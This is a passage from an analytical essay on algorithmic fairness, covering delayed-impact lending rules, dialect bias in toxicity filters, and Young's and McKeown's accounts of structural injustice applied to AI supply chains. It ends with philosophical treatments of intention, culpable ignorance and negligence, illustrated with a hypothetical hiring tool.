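Even an agreed measure of fairness can backfire over time. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) proved that common fairness rules can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than it would be without them.

In another example with invented figures, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100. Out of 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group, 20 have an 80% chance of repaying, 30 have a 50% chance, and the rest have a lower chance. If a bank lends only to the safest 20, their scores rise by 20 points on average, and the average score for all 100 applicants rises by 4 points.

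Now suppose a rule requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, and it approves 50% of the advantaged group. It then also has to lend to the 30 riskier applicants, who lose an average of 25 points each. The disadvantaged group's average score falls by 3.5 points. Everyone who supported the rule may have wanted to help these borrowers, but the rule leaves more of them with a default on their records.

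The result depends on the bank judging risk correctly. If the 30 applicants really had an 80% chance of repaying and the bank underestimated it, the rule would help them. Liu and colleagues found that a natural form of measurement error widens the range of conditions in which fairness rules work well. An official who suspects that past discrimination has made good borrowers look risky therefore has a better case for equal approval rates than one who trusts the scores.

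Engineers can also design the rule to account for its later effects. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, devised a training method that keeps the probability of producing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. With enough data, the method finds a fair model if one exists. A government could instead make defaulting on a loan less damaging, as in the lending reforms that Zhang and Hosoi modelled.

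### Filters that silence the people they protect

Online platforms use toxicity filters partly to protect minorities from abuse, but the filters often remove what those minorities write. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

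One cause is that abusive comments often mention minorities. If most of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are insults, a filter can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. It may then block a man's wedding announcement because it contains the word.

A neutral rule about what to remove can worsen the effects of biased toxicity scores. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.4 in standard English and 0.72 in African American English. A platform that removes everything above 0.7 would remove only the African American English version.

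Commercial products have similar faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They blocked too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hatred. They also missed hateful posts targeting minorities when the posts used coded language instead of slurs.

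Platforms are starting to use language models that are given a moderation policy written in ordinary language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. One model's policy defined hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which doesn't describe friendly use of a reclaimed word, so bad policies can't fully explain the disagreement. When the researchers added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

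Image generators provide a cleaner test because researchers can compare them with and without safety measures. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that unguarded image generators treated five English dialects much alike, and that the disparity came mostly from the filters on users' prompts. One filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard English. A different safety method, SLD, avoided most of this overblocking, so developers don't have to give up safety to treat dialects fairly.

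Developers filter training data to keep out low-quality and toxic text, but *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Later models therefore train on less ordinary writing in the dialect.

### Changing people or changing systems

Several remedies have worked, mostly by changing the information that people or programs use. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study did better with representative data, and the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm removed most of the algorithm's measured bias by changing what it predicted. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues reduced a toxicity filter's bias by adding harmless comments that mention minorities to its training data, without reducing its overall accuracy.

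Better information can also help human decision-makers. In a field experiment on hiring, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but that the gap closed when evaluators saw each applicant's score from an AI tool. The researchers calculated that using the tool would leave fewer women in the running than using no AI only if the tool were substantially biased against women.

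These results support the case for changing systems rather than attitudes. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2022) say that they and many colleagues were wrong to think that changing individual behaviour could solve society's problems cheaply. They call the results of such policies "disappointingly modest" and argue that the focus on individuals helps companies that oppose larger reforms. Their main topics include obesity, addiction and climate change, so their evidence bears on discrimination only indirectly.

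Some philosophers reject the choice between changing individuals and changing structures. In "A Plea for Anti-Anti-Individualism" (2016), Alex Madva argues that structural reform depends on individual psychology, because people have to support a reform, carry it out and not work around it. Haslanger has worried that talk of implicit bias distracts from unjust structures. Jennifer Saul replies in "(How) Should We Tell Implicit Bias Stories?" (2018) that it can but needn't, and that learning about bias can lead people to work on institutions. For example, a manager who finds that she marks down women's applications might start removing names from them.

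Madva and Saul are right that somebody has to want the change. Representative data costs money, and a company that doesn't care about errors for women has little reason to buy it. But people who want a fair system can still choose a poor remedy. Most of the engineers who received good technical advice didn't use it, and reminding engineers to care was not an adequate substitute for that advice.

The system can be changed without changing the algorithm. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that the only way to prevent discrimination is to address its deeper causes instead of adding "some optimization on top". She suggests governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

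### When motives make a difference

A helpful purpose doesn't remove the risks either. Since 2022 the Dutch national benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser before they fall into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still uses the algorithm despite criticism from the national auditors. In 2025 the auditors warned that staff who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes. What a parent tells a well-meaning adviser could therefore become evidence in an investigation.

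Motives matter more directly when people's judgements become data. In a 2022 study that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also reviews, Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs judged anti-Black posts toxic less often and objected more often to posts in African American English. If a company pays such people to label its training examples, their prejudice can end up in a filter built by engineers who don't share it. Replacing or retraining those labellers would then be a sensible remedy.

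Motives also affect whether anyone looks for a problem. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's officials cared enough about fairness to run those tests, publish what they were doing and give up a project they had worked on for years. Their good intentions didn't make the model fair, but they did keep the city from spending years screening applicants with an unreliable model.

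Another Dutch benefits agency, the UWV, may have been slower to act. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had had the analysis for ten months, since December 2025. The difference in fines doesn't show what anyone in the fraud unit intended, but an inquiry could examine what the board did in that time.

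## Who is responsible for structural injustice that AI systems worsen?

Many people contributed to the errors of Amsterdam's Smart Check, from the staff who produced its training records to the officials who approved it. Most of them seem to have done their jobs in good faith, so it is hard to say who should answer for them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known theory of responsibility for cases like this. She wrote about clothing factories and housing, and other philosophers have since applied her theory to AI.

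### Sandy's search for a home

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003), a lecture given at the University of Kansas, describes an invented woman called Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. A developer buys her run-down building to turn it into condominiums, and she has to leave. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work, so she decides to look for a flat nearer her job.

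The few flats near the shopping centre are too expensive for Sandy, and most of the suburban ones she can afford are on the other side of the city, so she buys a car with money she had meant for rent. She also applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord wants three months' rent in advance, as most landlords there do, but she has spent her savings on the down payment for the car and now faces homelessness.

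Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and an agent at a flat-finding service goes out of his way to help her. Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice. A shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing to the market and has little large-scale non-profit building, so her trouble is not bad luck in the way a lightning strike is. Nor is it her own fault, since she has kept to the rules.

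This argument shows that Sandy's trouble has social causes, but not every socially caused loss is unjust. Shopkeepers who lose customers to the internet, for example, don't necessarily suffer an injustice. Young accepts that some people will dispute her judgement, and assumes for the rest of the lecture that it is right. Risse (2011), in *Responsibility for Justice*, a review of Young's posthumous book of the same name, suggests that John Rawls's theory of justice could fill this gap. Rawls requires fair equality of opportunity, and allows inequalities only if no available reform would make the worst-off group better off. Risse adds that even a society that followed these principles might leave some people without adequate housing, so the theory doesn't automatically condemn what happens to Sandy.

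### What Young means by structure

Young describes a social structure as a combination of rules, routine interactions, resources, and physical things such as roads and buildings. People have to act within it, and it changes slowly. Sandy has to contend with the deposit rule, her lack of savings, and bus routes and roads that planners laid out long ago.

Structures exist only through what people do. Young takes up the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people reproduce a structure by acting on their knowledge of it. Sandy and many of her neighbours believe that the suburbs are safer and more comfortable than the city. When families move there because of this belief, money, shops and good schools follow. This makes the belief truer and suburban flats harder for Sandy to afford.

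The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre supplied the idea that many people's actions can combine into a result none of them wanted. Presumably no one intends tenants to skimp on food and dental care to pay the rent, but that result limits what everyone can do next.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) says structural injustice exists when the combined effect of people's actions within institutions puts large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while letting others dominate or giving them abundant resources. To show that a disparity meets this definition, one must also show that the disadvantaged group faces a serious threat of this kind and that the same arrangements benefit others.

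### Liability and social connection

Young contrasts two ways of holding people responsible. Under the liability model, which comes from the law, someone is responsible for a harm if she caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what she was doing. Strict liability does not require fault, but a particular person or company still has to pay. Under the social connection model, people are responsible because their actions contribute to a process with unjust results, even if nobody can trace a particular result to a particular person.

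| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, which usually clears everybody else | All who contribute, including people who broke no rule |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal conduct | Something in normal conduct itself |
| Main concern | A harm that is over | A harm that will continue unless people intervene |
| How people share responsibility | Each answers for her own act | All share it, because nobody can separate out each person's part |
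| What they owe | Punishment or compensation | Joining with others to change the process |

Young wants to keep both models. A bank that refuses to lend in whole districts deserves blame, as does a landlord who lets a building decay. But punishing them would not end the general shortage of cheap housing, to which thousands of law-abiding buyers, lenders and planners also contribute.

Young's other main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and many of them used subcontractors. A factory owner at the bottom of such a chain may be close to bankruptcy and unable to raise wages alone. If activists get one bad factory closed, she expects two more to open elsewhere. A shopper who boycotts the clothes won't change conditions by herself either, but people can act together. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's council voted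 to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions.

Young says that the factory workers also share the responsibility, though she doesn't blame them. They have the most to gain from change and know the factories best, and schemes that leave them out often fail. But where employers sack or beat people who organise, the workers need support from people in safer positions.

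### Who in an AI supply chain should do what?

People and organisations that share responsibility can have different tasks. Lin and Chen list the four grounds that Young's book gives for deciding what each should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

A data supplier sells photographs from private skin clinics, most of whose patients have light skin. A developer uses them to train a program that detects skin cancer. The regulator approves the program because it caught 91.3% of cancers in the approval test, above the required 90%. A hospital group then buys it, and its doctors use it. The program catches 92% of cancers on light skin but only 78% on dark skin, and 95% of the cancers in the test were on light skin. Everyone has followed the rules, and nobody has compared the results by skin tone.

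| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Can collect photographs from other clinics | Profits from photographs that were cheap to collect | Weak, unless customers ask for better data | Can agree standards with other suppliers |
| Model developer | Chooses the data and tests, and when to sell | Profits from every sale | Mixed, since better data improves the product but costs money | Can build a shared test set with rivals |
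| Buyer (the hospital group) | Can demand results by skin tone before paying | Saves on specialists' time | Mixed, since it wants both fewer missed cancers and lower costs | Can bargain together with other hospitals |
| Operator (the doctor) | Can double-check a patient but can't retrain the program | Saves a little time | Strong, since she wants the right diagnosis | Can act through her professional body |
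| Regulator | Can change the rules for every developer | Gains little | Strong, if it takes its public duty seriously | Can bring the others together |

By the test of power, the regulator and the developer should act first. The regulator is especially well placed because it can require every developer to report results separately for each skin tone, so a careful company doesn't lose sales to a careless one. This is also the usual argument for enforcing labour standards by law.

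Privilege is a reason to ask more of those who benefit. Young argues that they can usually adapt to a change without serious hardship, and her argument doesn't require them to be guilty of anything. The developer can probably afford more photographs, while the doctor gains much less and has less to give up.

Patients with dark skin have the strongest interest in change, although they are not part of the supply chain. Young would give them particular influence over the remedy. Lin and Chen similarly recommend that developers involve marginalised groups when choosing which problem to work on and how to measure success. Young also notes that those with the most power to change a structure often have the most interest in keeping it, so less powerful people have to pressure them.

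Collective ability matters when people can achieve little alone but already belong to an organization. Suppose better photographs would cost the developer $3 million and each hospital group pays $200,000 a year for the program. The developer may accept losing one group, but if 20 groups that buy through one association threaten to leave, it stands to lose $4 million a year. Membership therefore gives each hospital group a reason to act that it would not have alone.

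These grounds can conflict, and Young gives no formula for weighing them. A small data supplier may have the power to collect better photographs but too little money to do it. Lin and Chen mention an alternative from the philosopher Robin Zheng, who suggests that people ask what their social roles require of them. That gives the doctor a clearer task, because part of being a good doctor is noticing and reporting which patients' cancers the program misses.

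### Should people who do nothing escape blame?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises an objection in her foreword to Young's book. Suppose a person has a duty to help change an unjust structure, and five years later she has done nothing. Her duty was forward-looking when she acquired it, but her failure is now in the past. Nussbaum asks why we shouldn't blame her for it, as we would for neglecting any other duty. If we never do, people can keep putting the duty off without moral consequences.

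Young allows us to criticise people who do too little, but she doesn't want to call this blame. One practical reason is that people who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and a movement for reform needs many of them as allies. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* quotes her remark that resentment "allows those who lay blame to wallow in the past".

This reason is about whether it is wise to express blame, so it can't show that nobody deserves it. The practical claim is also doubtful. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a review essay, points out that blaming Nike helped campaigners mobilise shoppers against sweatshops, partly because the shoppers wore Nike's shoes. The philosopher Smyth argues more generally that Young's model neglects the role of the emotions in morality.

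Young's better reply is that this responsibility leaves people a lot of discretion, since nobody can work on every injustice she contributes to. A doctor who ignores the skin-cancer program because she spends her evenings campaigning for cheaper housing hasn't clearly failed in her responsibility. But this defence doesn't cover someone who could easily help and never acts against any injustice. Nussbaum seems right about that person, and Young could agree without blaming people merely for taking part in the structure.

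The review essay also argues that the liability model can cover more than Young thinks. She assumes that people are liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without their actions. Many lawyers reject that test. If two people start separate fires that join and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Likewise, blaming a factory owner for dangerous conditions doesn't clear the companies that demanded faster and cheaper production. The essay adds that Young never says exactly what "contributing" to an injustice means, although her own model depends on it.

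This is a fair criticism of Young's account of liability. But both people in the example did something plainly wrong by starting a fire, while someone who buys a renovated flat has not. A defender of liability could argue that the buyer should pay without being guilty, as under strict liability. The two sides would then agree that blameless contributors can owe something, and disagree mainly about whether they owe money or a share in collective reform.

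### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

Young's model makes most people responsible for many injustices at once. Critics say this asks too much of them. It may also lead to little action, because anyone can wait for someone else to act. In the skin-cancer example, the hospital could wait for the regulator, the regulator for complaints from doctors, and the doctors for a better program.

Young replies that the worst and most widespread violations of basic rights come first, and that the four grounds then direct people to where they can do the most. Himmelreich and Lim reject two simpler answers. The first is that everyone is responsible together, which in practice leaves the job to the state. They object that large technology companies now shape people's prospects too, so these companies can't leave justice to governments. The second is that nobody is responsible because nobody meant any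 harm, which they say confuses responsibility with blame.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown gives a firmer answer by separating three kinds of structural injustice. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise them:

- A pure structural injustice arises from people acting in morally acceptable ways, with no ill intent and no wish to exploit anyone.
- An avoidable one continues because powerful agents could change the structure but fail to do so.
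- A deliberate one continues because powerful agents who could change the structure keep it in place for their own gain.

McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustice, which changes the conclusion about both of Young's main examples. Homelessness is avoidable because rich states have the means to end it, so on this view Sandy's government is to blame, though her landlord may not be. Sweatshops are a deliberate injustice because multinational companies threaten to leave countries that raise wages or improve conditions.

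One AI product could move through all three categories as what powerful people know and do about it changes, even if its accuracy stays the same. The skin-cancer program resembles a pure case while nobody has reason to suspect a problem. If the developer and the regulator learn of the accuracy gap and can close it but do nothing, the injustice is avoidable. If the developer then lobbies against separate tests to protect its sales, the injustice is deliberate.

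McKeown addresses the worry about waiting by identifying someone who can't wait. This also partly answers Nussbaum, since powerful agents who neglect their duty remain morally responsible. But it is hard to prove that an agent had the power to act. A company may say that rivals would take its customers if it spent more on safety, and sometimes that will be true. Someone has to check the company's finances and its competitors before calling the injustice avoidable.

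Sharma's master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (2025), applies McKeown's categories further up the supply chain. It classes the harm from mining minerals for AI hardware as avoidable, because years of reporting have made it foreseeable. It classes the exploitation of workers as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain the conditions that make it profitable. Sharma holds multinational technology companies such as Amazon and Google morally responsible because they have most of the power. Ordinary people may still share political responsibility in Young's sense.

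### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Writers on AI often describe the difficulty of finding someone responsible in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is the problem of "many hands", which Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on bias in computer systems, discussed that year in "Accountability in a Computerized Society". So many people help to build and run a computer system that it is hard to say who should answer for the harm it does. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, which were the work of different people.

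Some machines learn from experience, so their makers can't predict or fully control what they will do. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would therefore be unfair to hold the makers responsible for how these machines behave, and that the users have no better control over it. There may then be nobody to hold responsible, even if a single engineer built the whole machine.

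Lin and Chen relate two problems to the usual conditions for liability. Because many people contribute to an AI system, it is difficult to show that any one of them had enough control. AI models are also opaque, so it is difficult to show that anyone, even an engineer, knew enough.

Structural cases mainly raise the problem of many hands, which can arise without a computer, as it does in Sandy's story. Suppose the American hospitals that chose patients by predicted cost had instead used a printed form that added up each patient's bills from the year before. Everyone could have understood the form, but it would still have put many Black patients too low on the list, and responsibility would still have been divided among those who designed, bought and used it.

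Nissenbaum's cases also differ from Young's. Several people may each have been partly at fault for the Therac-25 accidents, which Nissenbaum discusses, so an investigator could in principle divide the blame among them. In a purely structural case of the kind Young describes, the investigator could trace everyone's part and still find that nobody was at fault.

An AI model that nobody fully understands can add a real gap in knowledge, but the gap may not last. Even if the engineers can't explain why the skin-cancer program misses tumours on dark skin, anyone with enough labelled photographs can find out that it does. Once this is known, people who keep using the program are choosing to do so, and the next question is whether they are being careless.

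### Do the AI cases show an injustice?

Young's theory is about who should put right an injustice, so applying it to AI requires showing that there is one. Himmelreich and Lim's main example is the cost-predicting health program, which they call a clear case of racial injustice, but they set aside the question of what makes it unjust. They also misreport a figure, writing that only 17.7% of Black patients got the help, when 17.7% was the Black share of the patients selected.

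Much of their discussion is about why hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. Their explanations show that the disparity is structural, but not that it is unjust. The injustice is easy to argue for here, though, because the hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest need, and Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score. Someone can object to that without accepting any particular theory of equality.

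Himmelreich and Lim recommend that those who govern AI rely on a theory of justice. They think weighing harms against benefits misses small disadvantages that add up over a lifetime, and that companies' lists of values are often too vague to guide anyone. In their view, justice requires that those who hold power can justify its use to the people subject to it. That is a useful demand to make of a company or a government, but people also disagree about justice, so relying on a theory of it would not end disagreement.

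Lin and Chen make injustice part of their definition of AI bias, which exists when AI systems and other social factors together worsen inequalities, exposing some groups to "undeserved burdens" and giving others "unearned benefits". Anyone who uses this definition has to show that the burdens are undeserved, and Lin and Chen's health care examples do so to different degrees. One example is that most of the American medical data used to train AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. That is a reason to test a program before using it in Alabama, but it doesn't show that anyone there has had worse care.

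Their best example is a study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021). Patients who are poorer, less educated or not white report more pain from knee arthritis, even when doctors grade their X-rays the same as other people's. The researchers trained a program to predict patients' pain reports from the X-rays, instead of copying the doctors' grades. Its scores explained much more of the extra pain than the doctors' grades did. The X-rays therefore contained signs of disease that the standard guidelines missed. Those guidelines were decades old and drew mostly on white British patients.

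This is unjust if people with equally severe disease should have equal access to treatment, which few would deny. The study also supports Lin and Chen's case for collective action. The engineers chose a good target variable, but they could do so only because someone had collected X-rays and pain reports from a varied group of patients. Lin and Chen therefore ask institutions to gather and share such data, and developers to include the public in deciding how to measure success.

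Branford and Kraft make a more ambitious argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. They see benchmarks as a source of structural injustice to smaller laboratories and marginalised researchers, and to people whom the resulting models serve badly. They rely on Young's earlier work on oppression:

- Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to raise scores on tests that a few rich companies are best placed to profit from.
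- Marginalisation occurs when laboratories without enough computing power can't compete, and when work on less common languages gets little attention.
- Powerlessness occurs when researchers and users have to accept tests that they had no part in choosing.
- Cultural imperialism occurs when tests based on one culture's knowledge pass for neutral measures.

They have good evidence that many benchmarks are flawed. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half either didn't define what they measured or used a disputed definition. Kraft and two colleagues had also examined 20 sets of test questions and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places.

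Some of the other evidence concerns particular companies. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". These cases fit the liability model because we can name the companies and say what they did.

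The structural argument is less secure. Branford and Kraft reason that if a benchmark mostly tests knowledge of the West, developers have little reason to pay for data about other places, and their models will work less well for people there. This is plausible, but they don't test whether changing a benchmark changes the models. They also anticipate the objection that expensive research always excludes somebody, and answer that research looks so expensive only because the benchmarks reward expensive models. This may be true, but it doesn't show that a laboratory is treated unjustly when it gets less prestige than a richer one. People whose languages the models handle badly have a stronger complaint than researchers whose papers get fewer citations.

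Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable in McKeown's sense, because its harms are now foreseeable and the most influential companies could change the system. A single company can publish fairer tests, but it can't make researchers, journalists and regulators take notice of them. Branford and Kraft themselves say that no single actor created the race for high scores. The largest companies could probably change the system if they acted together, for example by agreeing to report results for many more languages. If so, their responsibility rests on what Young calls collective ability as much as on any one company's power.

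## Do good intentions excuse the people who build a harmful system?

People can share a duty to reform an unjust structure without deserving blame for it, though some may deserve blame for their own part in it. Builders of a harmful system often defend themselves by saying they meant well. The strength of that excuse depends mainly on what they knew about the harm and what they did to find out.

Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The harm could be any of these:

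- Intended harm is harm the builders aimed at, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- Foreseen harm is harm they expected and accepted but did not aim at.
- Foreseeable harm is harm they did not expect, but would have expected if they had taken reasonable care.
- Unforeseeable harm is harm that reasonable care would not have revealed.

Matthew quotes a similar comparison of employers who hire few Black applicants on purpose, those who know their policy has that effect but don't intend it, and those who don't realise that it does. All three could have identical hiring figures. The comparison doesn't distinguish employers who couldn't have known about the effect from those who never checked, and with software that difference often matters most.

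According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually think that someone deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and enough awareness of what she was doing. They disagree about how specific that awareness must be. On a strict view, the builders of a hiring tool must have believed that it might reject qualified women. On a looser view, they need only have believed that it might harm somebody, and few people who build hiring tools today could deny believing that.

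### Harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when people may cause harm that they foresee. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if she intends only to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual conditions:

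- The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Many versions of the doctrine of double effect also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that the agent must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Defenders say this can be permissible, but that it is wrong to bomb civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, even if the same number die.

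Writers mostly apply the doctrine of double effect to deaths, but a weaker version also makes sense for lost jobs. On this version, a harm needs a better justification when it is someone's means than when it is a side effect. Suppose an employer with 5,000 applicants uses a tool that passes slightly fewer women than men. She has tried the alternatives, and her human recruiters passed even fewer women. The doctrine may permit this, but it forbids another employer from choosing the same tool to save money on parental leave, because excluding women is his means of saving it.

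"We foresaw it but didn't intend it" is not a defence by itself. A doctor must not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain. Likewise, an employer must not accept a large gap in outcomes between groups for a small saving, or leave a gap that a cheap change would close.

It can be hard to say what counts as a side effect. Suppose an employer says he wants only reliable staff, and his tool finds them by marking down everyone who took time off to raise children. Excluding mothers is so close to his method that calling it a side effect seems artificial. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

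People's judgements about intention also depend on whether they approve of the result. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman started a profitable programme and said he didn't care how it affected the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Someone who says that a firm "meant" its tool to reject women may partly be expressing how bad they think the result is.

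### When is ignorance an excuse?

Builders who did not foresee a harm can plead ignorance. The philosopher Holly Smith, quoted in Talbert's *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* (2013), calls ignorance of what one is doing "the pre-eminent example of an excuse that forestalls blame". But the excuse is weaker if the ignorance is the person's own fault. Smith traces such cases to an earlier "benighting act", by which someone keeps herself ignorant. For example, a manager who cancels a fairness test in January might release an unfair tool in March without knowing it is unfair.

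The manager deserves blame for cancelling the test if she had no good reason to do it. It is less clear whether she also deserves blame for the release. Smith (1983) distinguishes three answers: culpable ignorance is no excuse, a partial excuse, or a full excuse. If it is a full excuse, she is to blame only for cancelling the test in January.

Luck makes the choice difficult. Suppose a manager at another firm cancels the same test, but her tool turns out to be fair. If culpable ignorance fully excuses the release, the two managers deserve equal blame, which seems right because they behaved identically. But then the manager whose tool denied hundreds of women a job interview is to blame only for canceling the test.

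The philosopher Gideon Rosen doubts that we can often blame people even for the earlier failure. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he imagines a walker who strays onto private land. The walker is to blame if he carelessly ignored the signs, but not if he watched for them and missed them, even though he could have looked up the boundary in the municipal office before he set out. The duty is to take reasonable steps to find out. Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), calls any breach of this duty "mismanagement" of one's opinion.

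Rosen argued in a 2004 paper that this kind of failure needs the same scrutiny as any other act. The manager didn't know the tool was unfair when she released it, because she had cancelled the test. She cancelled it because she thought a program that never sees an applicant's sex can't discriminate by sex. Because she had learned this from colleagues she respected and nothing had led her to question it, she didn't believe she was doing anything wrong at any point.

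Rosen argues that blame must begin with an act the person did while believing, all things considered, that she should not do it. If each failure to find out was itself due to ignorance, we have to keep looking further back for such an act. There may not be one, and outsiders can rarely tell whether there was. Rosen therefore thinks we are seldom entitled to be confident that someone who acted from ignorance is to blame.

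Rosen applies the same reasoning to ignorance of right and wrong. One of his examples is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not for his daughters'. The father bears his daughters no malice, and everyone he takes seriously would make the same choice. Rosen thinks the father wrongs his daughters but doesn't deserve blame, because he would have needed unusual moral insight to see the problem.

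Critics have replied in several ways:

- Some say that a person can know she is doing wrong without consciously thinking about it at the time. Otherwise she could escape blame by keeping the thought out of her mind.
- Alexander Guerrero argues that knowing an act might well be wrong can be enough for blame. The manager would then be to blame if she suspected that the tool was unfair and released it anyway.
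- William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that ignorance is culpable if someone could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to do so through vices such as laziness or overconfidence. She doesn't need to have recognised the vice.

Neil Levy objects to FitzPatrick that we can't reasonably expect an overconfident person to doubt himself, because he sees no reason to. This fairly describes how overconfidence feels, but if it were an excuse, people would become less blameworthy as they became more arrogant. Guerrero's reply suits engineering better because firms often write down a product's risks before releasing it, and a manager who has signed a document that lists bias as a risk can't say the possibility never occurred to her.

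Even if Rosen is right, his argument gives technology firms no special excuse, because it would also excuse many people who hurt others on purpose but thought they were justified. The argument is only about blame, so it does not remove the firm's duty to repair the tool.

### Negligence

Negligence depends on how much care someone took, whatever their motive. A kind engineer who skips a necessary test is still negligent. We may criticise a spiteful colleague who runs every test, but not for negligence.

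Rosen distinguishes a person of ordinary prudence, who does what is normally required to protect others, from one of maximal prudence, who does everything in her power. He generally requires only ordinary prudence, but he expects more of experts. When people trust someone with an important decision because of her special competence, she may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out.

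In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a fairness test costs $20,000 and an unfair tool would cost applicants $500,000 in lost wages. If there is a 1% chance that the tool is unfair, the expected loss is $5,000, and skipping the test is not negligent. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50,000, and skipping it is. New evidence can therefore make the same conduct negligent, even if nobody's motives have changed.

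The formula is only a rough guide, since the firm pays for the test while strangers bear the loss, and unfair treatment is hard to price. "Ordinary" care also can't just mean whatever firms usually do. If no firm in an industry tests for bias, they may all be careless even though each is following the custom.

### One hiring tool at four stages

A hypothetical software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. The tool doesn't use applicants' sex, but it learns from past records that people with gaps in their employment tend to leave sooner, and it ranks them lower. Women have more of these gaps, mostly because they more often stop work to look after children or relatives.

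Before launch, when nobody has yet written about this problem, the engineers compare results for men and women and find no difference. The records they have come from recent graduates with few employment gaps. If reasonable care required no more than this comparison, the harm was unforeseeable and they are not to blame. If they had made no comparison, their good faith would clear them of malice but not of carelessness.

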